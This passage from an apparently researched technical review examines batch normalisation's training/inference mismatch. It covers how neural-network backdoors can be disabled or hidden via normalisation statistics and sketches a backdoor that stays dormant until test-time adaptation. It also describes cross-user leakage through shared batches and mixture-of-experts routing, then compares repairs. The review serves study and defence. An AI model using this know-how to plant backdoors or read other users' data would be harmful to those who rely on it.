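| Different for each image | 98.0 | 0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Blended into the image | 99.9 | 1.1 | 99.3 | 93.0 |
| Slight warping | 99.7 | 2.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Faint wave pattern | 99.8 | 0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Zhou and colleagues explain that a trigger pushes certain normalised values above zero, while clean images leave them below zero, so a ReLU passes on only the triggered values. In the example channel, a clean 4 becomes −0.22 and a triggered 10 becomes 2.0. Raising the running mean towards 10 brings the triggered value down towards zero. It also lowers the clean values, which may explain the 6-point loss of clean accuracy for the blended trigger.

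The researchers conclude that backdoors are hidden in the batch normalisation layers, but one of their own networks, a VGG16 with no batch normalisation, had a backdoor that worked every time. Their experiment shows that changing the statistics can disable a backdoor, but it doesn't show that the statistics contain it. The defender must also know the trigger. For the four attacks in the table, the researchers didn't have to find it because they generated the triggered images themselves.

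Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, use the corrected statistics only for triggered images, to avoid harming clean ones. They first estimate the trigger with an existing detection method and calculate how far it shifts each channel. In the example, the shift is 6, and adding it to the stored mean gives 10.6, so a triggered 10 becomes −0.22, the same value as a clean 4.

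In a simplified two-class classifier, triggered inputs are provably more likely to get their correct label as the statistics get closer to the corrected values. None of the trained weights change.

### Backdoors that falsify explanations

Some tools explain an image classifier's answer with a map of the pixels that influenced it. If a trigger causes a wrong answer, the map may highlight the trigger and reveal the attack. An attacker can therefore fine-tune a network so that the trigger changes the map, the answer, or both. In one version, the trigger changes the answer but the map still looks normal.

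Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, compared the weights of 36 networks before and after such attacks. In networks with batch normalisation, the convolutional weights changed very little. They changed more in networks that had no batch normalisation or had a fixed scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. Kadir and colleagues infer that $\gamma$ and $\beta$ help to encode the backdoor, so the other weights change less.

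Their defence replaces each batch normalisation layer at inference with one that uses batch statistics and has no scale or shift. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against an attack that changes both the answer and the map. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 1–10%, depending on how the network produced its explanations and how the attacker had trained the backdoor. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 10% to 71–85%. The defence was less reliable on traffic signs, where one attack still worked 57% of the time.

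The replacement layer removes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and also changes the statistics, but Kadir and colleagues did not test the two changes separately. The stored statistics may therefore have contributed to the backdoor, or batch statistics may have removed part of the trigger's effect. The defence greatly reduced attack success with a single image, but it worked best with more than five images per batch, which gives up batch isolation.

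Leaving batch normalisation out of the network does not prevent these attacks. In tests on networks without it, the trigger still changed the answer every time. With normalisation layers whose scale and shift were not trainable, the trigger worked between 86% and 100% of the time.

### A backdoor that works in only one mode

The backdoors in Kadir and colleagues' networks worked in inference mode and mostly failed after the replacement. This does not show that the backdoors depended on the mode, because the replacement changed $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which plain training mode would have kept. A limited search found no published backdoor designed to be dormant in one mode and active in the other.

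Editing the stored statistics alone would affect only inference mode. Lowering the running mean in the backdoored example from 4.6 to −1.4 would turn a clean value of 4 into 2.0, which normally indicates the trigger. But this would also make the network misclassify ordinary images, so a simple accuracy test would expose the edit.

For a backdoor that is active in only one mode to stay hidden, the two modes would have to agree on ordinary images and differ on triggered ones. The attacker would probably need to control the training, or change the weights as well as the statistics. They would also need to know which mode the victim uses for testing and which for deployment. Most people use inference mode for both, and a backdoor active only in that mode would be no better hidden than an ordinary one.

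The opposite design would be more useful to an attacker. A backdoor that is dormant in inference mode could pass the usual tests, then become active when the owner switches to batch statistics for test-time adaptation. It would have to work across many batches, or the attacker would have to supply some of the images. A defender could search for triggers in both modes. Recalibration might not remove the backdoor, because it changes only the stored statistics, which the model doesn't use when it normalises with batch statistics.

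Even a small dependence on how a model runs may be enough for a backdoor. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) studies backdoors that rely on tiny numerical differences in a network's calculations. Changing the batch size can stop them from working, either by altering those differences or by moving the target image to a position in the batch that the attacker didn't expect. The gap between batch normalisation's two modes is usually much larger than a rounding error, so an attacker would have a larger difference to exploit.

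## What working systems and an audit of public models show

A backdoor that is dormant in inference mode would work only against a victim who normalises with batch statistics. Some engineers do this by accident, by leaving a network in training mode. Others switch on batch statistics to fix poor accuracy, without realising that each result then depends on the other inputs in the batch. First-hand accounts show how such mistakes happen but not how often. Researchers who audited 1,680 public model files found 269 in which one user's input could affect another's result, but the cause was a method of compressing numbers, not batch normalisation.

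### Too few batches for the averages to settle

HarfangLab's *AI*, a blog post from a security company, describes a prototype network for finding similar executable files. The engineers first trained it on only 5,000 files from three families. It did badly on new files, as they expected with so little data, but it also did badly on its training files, which it had fitted closely during training. The engineers had prepared the files the same way both times and eventually traced the difference to batch normalisation. Training had used so few batches that the running statistics were still close to their starting values of 0 and 1.

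Whether this explanation works depends on the momentum. With batches of 32, one pass through 5,000 files gives about 157 updates. The starting values would still have about 21% of the weight at Keras's default momentum, but almost none at PyTorch's. HarfangLab gives neither the momentum nor the batch size. It also doesn't report recalibrating the network, which would have tested the diagnosis directly.

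The engineers removed batch normalisation while using the small dataset. They put it back for a much larger one, where training included enough batches for the averages to settle, and batch normalisation improved accuracy.

### Networks left in training mode

A newly created PyTorch network is in training mode, and loading saved weights doesn't change that. The PyTorch tutorial *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) warns four times that the engineer must switch the network to inference mode before using it, or the results will be inconsistent.

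Leaving a network in training mode at inference is an easy mistake to miss because the network still produces answers, which may be good if the batches are large and varied. The worst case is a single input in a layer with no image positions to average over. Each channel then has only one value, which is its own mean, so the layer subtracts the value from itself and outputs $\beta$ whatever the input was. A reinforcement learning agent that handles one observation at a time would then choose its actions without any information from the observation, unless the software rejected a batch of one.

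Stable-Baselines3, a reinforcement learning library, contained mistakes of this kind. Version 1.2.0, from September 2021, corrected the library's predictions by switching networks between the two modes. It also kept the target networks of three algorithms in inference mode throughout training. A target network is a slower-changing copy of the main network that supplies the values the main network learns to predict. Another release fixed a different fault, in which updates to the target networks left out the running means and variances, so these networks normalised with statistics that did not belong to their weights.

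### Export to other formats

Engineers often convert a trained network to another format before they deploy it, and the mode can also end up wrong during conversion. ONNX is an open format that many programs can read. Its *BatchNormalization* specification gives each batch normalisation layer its own mode setting, which defaults to inference.

In the forum thread *Running_mean and running_var of batch_norm are not correctly exported to onnx*, a user exported a ResNet-18 in training mode and found that the running statistics in the resulting file differed from the originals. A reply pointed to a warning that PyTorch prints when someone exports a network in training mode to version 11 or earlier of the ONNX format, because those versions cannot represent batch normalisation correctly in that mode. The export itself may also have changed the statistics, since it usually involves running the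 network on a sample input, which would update them in training mode.

Switching modes after export can also fail. According to comments in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.ao.quantization.pt2e.export_utils*, the usual command for inference mode does not switch an exported model's batch normalisation layers, so a separate conversion has to rewrite them.

Anemone220's bug report *BatchNormalization ignores training_mode attribute, always uses training=True* described a similar problem in Apache TVM, a compiler that prepares networks for particular hardware. The test network had a single batch normalisation layer set to inference mode, but TVM imported it in training mode. The first output was 0.66 instead of −0.007, and the largest error was 2.76. These numbers don't indicate how badly a real network would be affected, because the test used invented running statistics that did not match its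 random input.

This may not be a bug. Apache TVM's own tests run a conversion for inference after importing a model, and the script in the bug report omits that step. But an engineer could just as easily omit it, and might then unknowingly deploy a network in training mode.

Some engineers may deliberately run batch normalisation in training mode at inference. In 2023, baijumeswani proposed a change called *Batchnorm training mode support in a minimal build* to ONNX Runtime, a program that runs ONNX models. Another developer objected that the change removed training mode from the standard releases and that some models exported for inference rely on that mode, but did not name any.

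### Frozen layers

Fine-tuning adapts a trained network to a new task, often with little data. Engineers commonly freeze the early layers to keep their weights fixed. In version 2.1.5 of Keras, a frozen batch normalisation layer kept its old running statistics for inference but still normalised with batch statistics during training. The later layers therefore learned from inputs normalised with the new data's statistics, which were replaced by the old data's statistics at inference.

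Datumbox's *The Batch Normalization layer of Keras is broken* reports a small experiment that froze the first 140 layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained the rest for ten passes on 200 small photographs of cats and dogs. The test used the same 200 photographs, so a network that had memorised them should have scored close to 100%. Accuracy was 100% in training mode but 86% in inference mode. With a modified version of Keras, in which frozen layers also used running statistics during training, accuracy in inference mode was 94.5% after the first pass and 100% after the third.

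Keras's developers rejected that modification but later changed the behaviour themselves, so that a frozen batch normalisation layer now runs in inference mode. This is an exception, because in Keras freezing a layer and choosing its mode are otherwise separate decisions.

Datumbox also suggests a way to detect the problem in a two-class classifier. If accuracy is near 50% but the network scores almost every example of one class higher than the examples of the other, the network has probably learned the task. The wrong statistics have shifted all the scores to one side of the threshold.

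### A repair that gives up batch isolation

In the forum thread *Trained ResNet doesn't work in eval mode, behaves strangely*, a PyTorch user described a ResNet-50 that had about 93% accuracy in training mode but only 50% on the same images in inference mode. After the user deleted the stored means and variances, the outputs were correct again, but only with batches of 64, the size used in training. Without stored statistics, PyTorch uses those of the current batch, so the network was still normalising as it does in training.

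One participant in the thread *Performance highly degraded when eval() is activated in the test phase* wrote that the same repair, turning off the running statistics, had solved the problem. Another was training a network to recognise gestures in video with only three to five examples per processor, few enough to cause a mismatch on their own.

In a third thread, *Conflict between model.eval() and .train() with multiprocess training and evaluation*, a user replies that the repair is flawed because each result then depends on the rest of the batch. The user adds that an image processed alone would get a much worse result than it would in a batch.

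That warning is about accuracy, but the repair also affects security. An online service that used it on batches mixing images from several customers would have the weakness that Wu, Jia and colleagues exploited in test-time adaptation, even if its owner never intended to adapt the network. If the running averages were merely out of date, recalibrating them would restore the accuracy without letting one customer's images affect another's results.

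We can't estimate from these accounts how often such mistakes occur, because people write to forums mostly when a network fails, and nobody knows how many networks work. Large errors are also more likely to be noticed. Users will look for help if accuracy falls from 93% to 50%, but they may mistake a one-point loss for ordinary variation. The warnings in official documentation are better evidence that the mistakes recur, since developers had a reason to write them, but they don't give a rate either.

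### An audit of 1,680 model files

In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025), Küchler, Petrov and colleagues built a tool that checks whether a model keeps the users in a batch separate. They designed it to catch backdoors in a model's structure that let one user read or control another's results, but also ran it on ordinary public models.

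The tool gives each user's input a numbered label and follows the labels through every operation in the model. It doesn't need to list everyone who influenced a value. It only needs to know whether more than one person did, so each value carries just the lowest and the highest label that have reached it. When an operation combines two values, the tool combines their labels:

$$(a,b)\star(c,d)=\left(\min(a,c),\ \max(b,d)\right).$$

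Weights and other constants have a neutral label that doesn't affect other labels. If an output meant for user 4 has the label (4, 4), no other user can have influenced it. If the label is (1, 4), another user's input may have influenced the output, and the tool flags the model however small that influence might be.

In the earlier batch of 2, 4, 6 and 8, each value comes from a different user. In inference mode, batch normalisation combines the 8 only with stored constants, so its label stays at (4, 4). In training mode, ONNX defines the mean and variance as averages over every dimension except the channel, so they include values from all four users. The mean is therefore labelled (1, 4), and so is the 8 once the layer subtracts the mean from it.

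Under its general rule for operations that combine many values, the tool should flag batch normalisation in training mode and pass it in inference mode. Küchler and colleagues do not discuss batch normalisation, however, and the tool gives no verdict on a model containing any operation for which it has no rule.

The sample came from a collection of ONNX models on Hugging Face, a site where people share trained models. It covered 519 of the collection's 546 repositories, leaving out those with restrictive licences, and totalled about a terabyte. No file took longer than 30 minutes to analyse.

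| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved to keep users separate | 361 | 21.5% |
| Found to leak between users | 269 | 16.0% |
| No verdict | 1,050 | 62.5% |

A file could end up without a verdict if the tool lacked the exact size of any array in the model, couldn't identify which dimension separates the users, or had no rule for one of the operations. The proofs apply only to the input sizes tested. Someone could plant a backdoor that works only at other sizes, so Küchler and colleagues advise checking every version that a service will run.

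### Leaks from dynamic quantisation

Küchler and colleagues traced the leaks to dynamic quantisation. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time, and dynamic quantisation chooses the scale while the model runs. The operation in these files finds the lowest and highest values in the whole batch and spaces 256 levels evenly between them.

Suppose the values in a batch run from 0 to 8. The levels are then about 0.03 apart, and a 2 and a 4 barely change. If another user's input produces a value of 800, the levels are about 3.1 apart, and the 2 and the 4 both round to 3.1, which erases the difference between them. The malicious 22 similarly squeezed the other users' values together when batch normalisation ran in training mode.

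An attacker might use this to spoil other people's results, but Küchler and colleagues think the leak could be difficult to exploit. They did not try to exploit it in these models.

The 16% is not an estimate of how many online services leak. The audit included only the 8-bit and 16-bit versions of each model, so dynamic quantisation may be more common in the sample than in deployed models generally. It also counted two versions of the same model as two files. A leaky file is harmful only if a service puts different users' inputs in the same batch.

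The audit also doesn't show how often batch normalisation runs in training mode, because Küchler and colleagues don't report how many of the files contained the layer, and most of the files got no verdict.

### Language models and expert routing

Language models usually use layer normalisation, which doesn't mix different users' inputs, but other parts of the model can mix them. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. In one version, expert choice routing, each expert selects which of the batch's tokens it will process.

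Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and one user's token has the second-highest score. If another user submits a token that scores higher, the expert drops the first user's token, which may change that user's result. Two 2024 papers cited by Küchler and colleagues, one by Hayes and colleagues and one by Yona and colleagues, showed that routing in some widely used models unintentionally breaks batch isolation in this way. An attacker could use this flaw to extract other users' data, though not efficiently. Replacing batch normalisation with another method therefore does not guarantee batch isolation.

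### Present use and real incidents

Batch normalisation is still in use, mainly in convolutional networks. Networks that use it appear in research from 2025 and 2026, including Buglakova and colleagues' microscopy networks, the YOLOv8 object detector that Valadi and colleagues attacked, and Biswas's detectors for household and industrial devices. Software for running trained networks also supports it; for example, ROOT, the data analysis software developed at CERN, can read batch normalisation layers from ONNX files.

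These examples show that the layer isn't obsolete, but not how many deployed systems contain it. An attack through other inputs in the batch would also require the system to use batch statistics and process several people's inputs together. Probably far fewer systems meet these conditions, but the number is unknown.

The attacks by Wu, Jia and colleagues and by later researchers were experiments on benchmark images, and the failures that HarfangLab and the forum users described were accidents. None is evidence that anyone has attacked a working system through batch normalisation. Such an attack might be hard to recognise. If a malicious image caused a service to misclassify somebody else's photograph, the owner would see what looked like an ordinary mistake, and could confirm the cause only by running the photograph again without the rest of its batch.

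## Trials of repairs on trained networks

Recalibration needs only unlabelled images, so the PyTorch users who deleted their stored statistics could have tried it first. Other repairs require further training or training a new network from scratch. Nearly all the evidence for these repairs concerns accuracy, because researchers have seldom attacked a repaired network to see whether the repair made it easier or harder to fool.

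### Recalibration with unlabelled images

For recalibration, the owner runs batches of training images through the network in training mode, without changing its weights, and records each channel's mean and variance for every batch. The owner then combines these numbers into new running statistics. Wu and Johnson call this PreciseBN. They combine the means $\mu_j$ and variances $\sigma_j^2$ of $k$ batches as follows:

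$$\mu_{\text{run}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mu_j,\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{run}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2\right)-\mu_{\text{run}}^2.$$

This gives the variance of all the values pooled together. Suppose one batch contains 2 and 4, and the next contains 6 and 8. The batch means are 3 and 7 and both variances are 1, so the formula gives a mean of 5 and a variance of 30 − 25 = 5, the same as if all four values were in one batch. The original 2015 formula averages the batch variances and multiplies by $m/(m-1)$, which gives 2 here, but 8 or 10 if the values are paired differently. The original formula is correct on average but noisier when batches are small. Wu and Johnson found that the choice of formula made little difference to accuracy.

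Recalibration needs only 1,000 to 10,000 images. Partway through training, it cut the error of the network trained with 8,192 images per update from 52.8% to 39.4%, and using more than 1,000 images improved that result by only 0.02 percentage points. In the finished network, recalibrating with the smallest sample Wu and Johnson tried raised the error from 24.0% to 29.0%. They estimate that recalibrating after every pass through ImageNet would add about 0.5% to the computation needed for training.

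The batch size used for recalibration also matters. Each layer normalises with the batch statistics and passes the result on, so errors from small batches build up in the deeper layers. A network trained with a normalisation batch size of 2 had an error of 35.5% with its running averages. Recalibrating it on 10,000 images lowered the error to 34.4% with batches of 2 and to 32.0% with batches of 100 or more. Recalibration can usually use larger batches than training because it calculates no gradients and so needs much less memory. Even with large recalibration batches, most of the gap in error between this network and one trained with batches of 32 remains.

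Recalibration can help more when something other than ordinary training has changed the network. In Biswas's study of pruned traffic detectors, it restored most of their accuracy on one dataset and reduced the share of harmless traffic flagged as an attack from 56.3% to 33.3%, close to the unpruned detector's 28.6%. The repair took one pass over about 800,000 unlabelled training records. Updating only the running means achieved the whole gain, and updating only the first normalisation layer achieved 98% of it. On a second dataset, recalibration recovered only 38% of the loss. Biswas recommends it after any pruning and fine-tuning, which seems sensible because it changed the healthy detectors' F1 scores by only about 0.001.

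Newer kinds of network also need recalibration. *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026) describes networks that partly suppress some channels during training and switch them off completely at inference, which makes the statistics collected during training wrong. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) uses one model to generate the weights of another, and reports that recalibrating the new network on a small sample significantly improves its accuracy. It gives the test set as an example of suitable data. Test scores may be slightly too high after recalibration on the test set, because the test images have already influenced the network.

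In reinforcement learning the network keeps changing, and a full recalibration after every update would mean processing millions of samples each time. Xu and colleagues instead recalibrate at intervals, using batches from the agent's store of past experience. Using $M$ batches every $T$ updates adds at most $M/T$ of the computation needed for training, which is small when the intervals are long.

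### EvalNorm

Singh and Shrivastava (2019), in *EvalNorm*, proposed restoring self-dependency, an example's effect on its own statistics, at inference. Let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ be the mean and variance of a channel over the positions in a single image. EvalNorm normalises that image with

$$\hat{\mu}=a\mu_i+(1-a)\mu_{\text{run}},$$

$$\hat{\sigma}^2=c\,\sigma_i^2+(1-c)\,\sigma^2_{\text{run}}+c(1-c)(\mu_i-\mu_{\text{run}})^2,$$

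where $a$ and $c$ are between 0 and 1. If the other images in a training batch always had exactly the running mean and variance, setting both to $1/m$ would reproduce training mode. They vary a lot in small batches, however, and $1/m^2$ worked better in the experiments.

In the example channel, where the running mean and variance are both 4, inference mode normalises a value of 8 to 2.0. For a network trained on batches of four, EvalNorm normalises it to 1.22 with a weight of $1/m$ and to 1.73 with a weight of $1/m^2$. Training mode gave 1.34 in the original batch.

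The owner can also estimate $a$ and $c$ separately for each layer by running training images through the finished network and choosing the values that bring the corrected outputs closest to those in training mode. This requires no labels and does not change the weights. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. The results in the last two rows require a newly trained network.

| Method | Normalisation batch size 32 | Batch size 8 | Batch size 2 |
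|---|---|---|---|
| Running statistics | 76.0 | 73.7 | 64.8 |
| EvalNorm, $1/m^2$ | 76.3 | 74.5 | 70.1 |
| EvalNorm, estimated after training | 76.2 | 74.9 | 71.0 |
| Batch Renormalization | 76.0 | 74.2 | 70.9 |
| Group normalisation | 75.9 | 75.8 | 74.8 |

At a batch size of 2, EvalNorm gained 6.2 points, as much as Batch Renormalization did by changing how the network trains. Object detectors benefit because their large images often require tiny batches. In one detector fine-tuned with two images per batch, EvalNorm raised average precision from 24.8 to 30.2. EvalNorm helps little with larger batches. It is the inference correction that added only 0.13 points in the CIFAR-100 test by Kosson and colleagues.

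EvalNorm preserves batch isolation because it uses only stored values and the image itself. But the layer no longer applies a fixed scale and shift, so it needs more computation for each image. An attacker's image also affects the statistics used to normalise it, as in layer normalisation. Singh and Shrivastava did not test whether this makes the network easier or harder to fool.

### Frozen statistics late in training

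An owner who has labelled data and can train the network a little further can make a more thorough repair by freezing the running statistics and continuing to train the weights with them. The later layers then learn from the same values they will receive at inference.

Wu and Johnson froze the normalisation statistics for the last 20 of 100 passes through ImageNet. A network that had used a normalisation batch size of 2 for the first 80 passes finished with an error of 25.2%. That is much lower than the 32.0% from recalibration, although the recalibrated network had trained with 256 images per update instead of 1,024. Networks with large enough normalisation batches did slightly worse with frozen statistics than with ordinary batch normalisation, perhaps because freezing removes noise that helps them generalise.

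Engineers usually wait to freeze batch normalisation until a network has learned most of what it needs, because freezing too early would lose the faster training that batch normalisation provides. The method is popular in object detection, where engineers start from a network already trained to classify images.

Freezing the statistics also slightly raised robust accuracy in Xie and Yuille's experiments. Their networks were already being trained on adversarial examples, so the result does not suggest that freezing would protect a network trained without them.

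### Retraining with a penalty or a different layer

Someone who is willing to train a new network can discourage the mismatch from the start. Regularised batch normalisation, from Wang and colleagues, adds a penalty to the loss in every normalisation layer:

$$L+\sum_{\text{layers}}\left(\lambda_\mu\lVert\mu_B-\mu_{\text{run}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda_\sigma\lVert\sigma_B-\sigma_{\text{run}}\rVert_2^2\right).$$

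The numbers $\lambda_\mu$ and $\lambda_\sigma$ set the strength of the penalty. The gradient calculation treats the running statistics as constants, so training changes the weights to bring each batch's statistics closer to the running averages. At inference, the layer is ordinary batch normalisation and needs no extra computation.

Wang and colleagues tested the penalised version on ten language datasets, using two Transformer designs for each. It matched or beat layer normalisation in 17 of the 20 cases. Two of the three failures were on WMT16, the translation dataset with the largest mismatch. In the design that normalises before each block, the penalty reduced variance TID in the last layer from 30.1% to 12.1%, but the BLEU score rose only from 25.2 to 26.2, below layer normalisation's 27.3. Batch Renormalization reached 25.3. The researchers suspect WMT16's text is too varied for the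 penalty to remove the whole discrepancy.

Replacing batch normalisation with a batch-independent layer removes the mismatch. In the EvalNorm comparison, group normalisation lost about one point when the batch shrank from 32 images to 2, while batch normalisation with running statistics lost 11. Group normalisation also preserves batch isolation. However, the replacement requires retraining and adds work at inference, because group normalisation computes a mean and variance for every input.

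Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation is unlikely to stop adversarial examples, since Benz, Zhang and Kweon found networks using either method about equally vulnerable to them.

### Recalibrating for noise, fog and other changes

The repairs described so far rely on the network receiving images like those it trained on. If conditions have changed, the owner can recalibrate on unlabelled images from the new conditions. Wu and Johnson computed and stored statistics from 1,000 images for each of three corruptions in ImageNet-C, then tested a ResNet-50 on the remaining images. The table gives the error rates.

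| Test images | Statistics from ordinary training images | Statistics from images with the same corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4 | 52.5 |
| Changed contrast | 40.8 | 33.1 |
| JPEG compression | 40.4 | 36.7 |

The new statistics suit only the new conditions. When the network used statistics from the contrast images, its error on clean images rose from 23.4% to 39.7%. A camera recalibrated for fog might therefore do badly once the fog clears, unless its owner keeps both sets of statistics and knows when to switch.

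Matching the test data more closely doesn't always help. When Wu and Johnson recalibrated the normalisation statistics on the clean validation images themselves, the error rose slightly, from 23.4% to 23.8%. They suggest that the weights were trained on cropped and otherwise altered images, so statistics from unaltered ones did not suit them.

A few dozen images may be enough for the repair. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7% by re-estimating the batch normalisation statistics from 32 images. In a separate test on noisy CIFAR-10 images, even two images helped, and using more than 32 added little.

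The effect varied a lot between corruptions. At medium severity, recalibration raised a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 33.4% to 62.3%, but lowered it on brightened images from 90.4% to 82.6%. A network trained on brightened images scored only 91.6%, so there was little to repair and the new estimates mostly added errors.

There is also no general rule about which statistics to update. On CIFAR-10-C, the same network did better with new variances alone (79.3%) than with new means and variances (73.0%). On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 did worse after updating only the means or only the variances than with no update. In Biswas's pruned detectors, the whole gain came from updating the means.

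Benz and colleagues also took statistics from adversarial examples and found that this reduced robustness, but they do not report by how much. Zhang and colleagues had not found a useful benefit in their test with stored statistics either. There is therefore good evidence that recalibration works as a repair for noise or blur, but no evidence of comparable quality that it works as a defence against adversarial examples.

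### Small, mixed and ordered batches

Test-time adaptation takes the statistics from whatever images the network is processing, so the owner does not need to collect any in advance. Its published results often depend on convenient batches. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) reports that researchers commonly use batches of 200 images on the corrupted CIFAR datasets, and calls reliance on batch size at test time unrealistic.

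Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, identify batch normalisation as a main obstacle to stable adaptation when batches are small, mix several kinds of corruption, or contain classes in uneven proportions. In each case, the batch statistics depend on which images are grouped together as well as on the conditions the network should adapt to. Suppose cats usually produce a 6 or an 8 in the example channel and dogs a 2 or a 4. In a batch with all four values, both cat values are positive after normalisation. In a batch with only the two cats, the 6 becomes −1, and the next layer may treat it as a dog.

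Mixed batches are likely in an online service, where users may upload images with different amounts of compression. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* that the accuracy of existing adaptation methods fell by an average of 15.47% when batches contained several corruptions. Accuracy with the stored training statistics stayed stable as the number of corruptions and the batch size changed.

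Jiang and colleagues' method, FIND, sorts the images into groups before normalising them. At each layer, it links every image to the one with the most similar channel means, then calculates statistics for each connected group. Because a group may be small and lack some of the classes, FIND blends its statistics with the running ones. Jiang and colleagues report a 30% gain in accuracy over earlier methods on mixed batches. They did not test it against attacks. Grouping might separate a malicious image from some of the others, but an attacker could try to make it resemble the image they want misclassified.

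Adaptation is steadier with batch-independent layers, but not reliable. Niu and colleagues found that networks with group or layer normalisation could still collapse, assigning every image to the same class, when the adaptation method trained them to be more confident. A few images with very large gradients seemed to trigger the collapse, and leaving them out helped. The 2025 version also discourages the network's internal features from becoming too alike, and raised accuracy by a further 21.9% in one test with uneven classes.

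Other methods work on one image at a time. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) introduces OriTTA, which derives a fixed target for each class from the trained classifier and adapts the network so that its features move towards the target for the predicted class. It does not try to estimate statistics for the new conditions from a single image. With one image per batch, OriTTA had the highest average accuracy in all 16 combinations of network, test protocol and image order.

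Processing images one at a time prevents them from affecting each other through a shared batch, but it doesn't fully isolate them. In OriTTA, an image can still influence the results for later ones because the method keeps one earlier input for each predicted class and carries its adaptation forward.

### Networks with no normalisation layer left to repair

On small devices, there may be no running statistics left to update. In inference mode, batch normalisation is a straight line, so engineers often merge it into the preceding convolution. This is called folding. If the convolution has weights $W$ and no bias of its own, the folded version has

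$$W'=\frac{\gamma W}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2+\epsilon}},\qquad b'=\beta-\frac{\gamma\mu_{\text{run}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2+\epsilon}}.$$

Folding batch normalisation into the network's weights keeps the outputs the same and makes the network faster, but the mean and variance no longer exist as separate numbers that can be adapted. In *FORGE*, Rehan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that adapting the normalisation statistics of a network with 8-bit weights gained 20.1 points on CIFAR-10-C before folding and nothing afterwards.

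FORGE avoids this problem by saving two numbers per channel at the time of folding, $\beta$ and $|\gamma|$, which are the mean and standard deviation of the folded channel's output on ordinary training images. It then keeps running averages of the output's actual mean and variance, and rescales the output to match the saved values. In the example channel, fog turned 2, 4, 6, 8 into 1, 2, 3, 4, and the folded layer outputs −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0. Rescaling these to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same values training mode would have produced.

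Average accuracy rose from 50.4% to 71.3%. On a small processor, the adaptation used 6.8% more energy than inference alone and added 22 milliseconds per image. With single images, the running averages were too noisy until Rehan and colleagues slowed the updates so that the averages covered roughly 640 images.

Like other forms of adaptation, FORGE slightly reduced accuracy on brightened and JPEG-compressed images. A safeguard can turn FORGE off if it makes the network less confident during an initial trial. The safeguard prevented losses on all three benchmarks, but on Tiny-ImageNet it also prevented an 11-point gain by turning adaptation off every time.

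An owner who only wants to correct stale statistics doesn't need FORGE. They can recalibrate the original network and fold it again.

### Why trusted data and live inputs carry different risks

Recalibration and live adaptation can use the same formulas for the mean and variance, but they differ in who controls the result. In recalibration, the owner chooses the images, computes the statistics once and can test the network before anyone uses it. The statistics then stay fixed, so one user's input cannot change another's result. In live adaptation, each user's input affects the statistics, and the service returns its answers before anyone has checked them.

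Under the limit given earlier, 10 malicious images in a live batch of 200 can shift the average normalised value of the clean images by up to 0.23 in one layer. One malicious image among 1,000 used for recalibration could shift it by at most 0.03, but one among only 32 could shift it by up to 0.18. The small samples that work well against noise therefore offer less protection against malicious images.

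However, a poisoned recalibration would last longer than a malicious live batch, because bad stored statistics affect every user until somebody replaces them. A live batch affects only the images in it if the weights stay the same. If customers can submit images, an attacker can try to get some into the recalibration sample, so images from a service's own traffic are not trustworthy just because the owner processes them later.

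Even recalibration on trusted images has side effects. The new statistics summarise the images used, which matters if those images are private and others can read the model file. Recalibration may also strengthen a backdoor that is already in the weights, as in the earlier example of a triggered input.

FORGE's running averages carry information from each image to the next. That may be harmless on a device that serves one person, but anyone who can put objects in front of the device's camera can influence the averages. Rehan and colleagues did not test such an attack.

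Batch statistics can also be used safely if the rest of the batch is trusted. Wu and Johnson describe processing each new input alongside a set of training images. This keeps other users' inputs out of the calculation, but the network has to process the extra images as well.

### The repairs compared

The table leaves out RobustNorm, MedBN and mixtures of running and batch statistics because researchers proposed them mainly to resist attacks. The accuracy figures come from different networks and datasets, so they can't be used to rank the repairs. "Small batches" means a normalisation batch size of 2.

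| Repair | Data needed | Training needed | Effect on accuracy | Batch isolation | Tested with adversarial examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration on training images | 1,000–10,000 unlabelled images | None | Error 35.5% to 32.0% after small batches; little change after ordinary training | Kept | Partly: clean and adversarial sources gave nearly equal robustness |
| EvalNorm | None for the simple rule; otherwise unlabelled training images | None | Accuracy 64.8% to 71.0% after small batches | Kept | No |
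| Recalibration for new conditions | 32–1,000 unlabelled images from those conditions | None | Error 64.4% to 52.5% for noise; can worsen results on other images | Kept | Yes: Benz and colleagues found lower robustness |
| Batch statistics from live inputs | The inputs themselves | None | Large gains on uniform corrupted batches; losses on small or mixed ones | Lost | Yes: results conflict, and other users' inputs can cause errors |
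| FORGE | Live inputs and two saved numbers per channel | None | Accuracy 50.4% to 71.3% on corrupted images | Lost across successive inputs | No |
| Frozen statistics | Labelled training data | Last part of training | 25.2% error after small batches; slight loss after large ones | Kept | Yes: gains of 1.3–3.3 points within adversarial training |
| Regularised batch normalisation | Labelled training data | Full | Matched or beat layer normalisation in 17 of 20 cases | Kept | No |
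| Group normalisation | Labelled training data | Full | 74.8% accuracy with small batches, against 64.8% for batch normalisation | Kept | Yes: about as vulnerable as batch normalisation |
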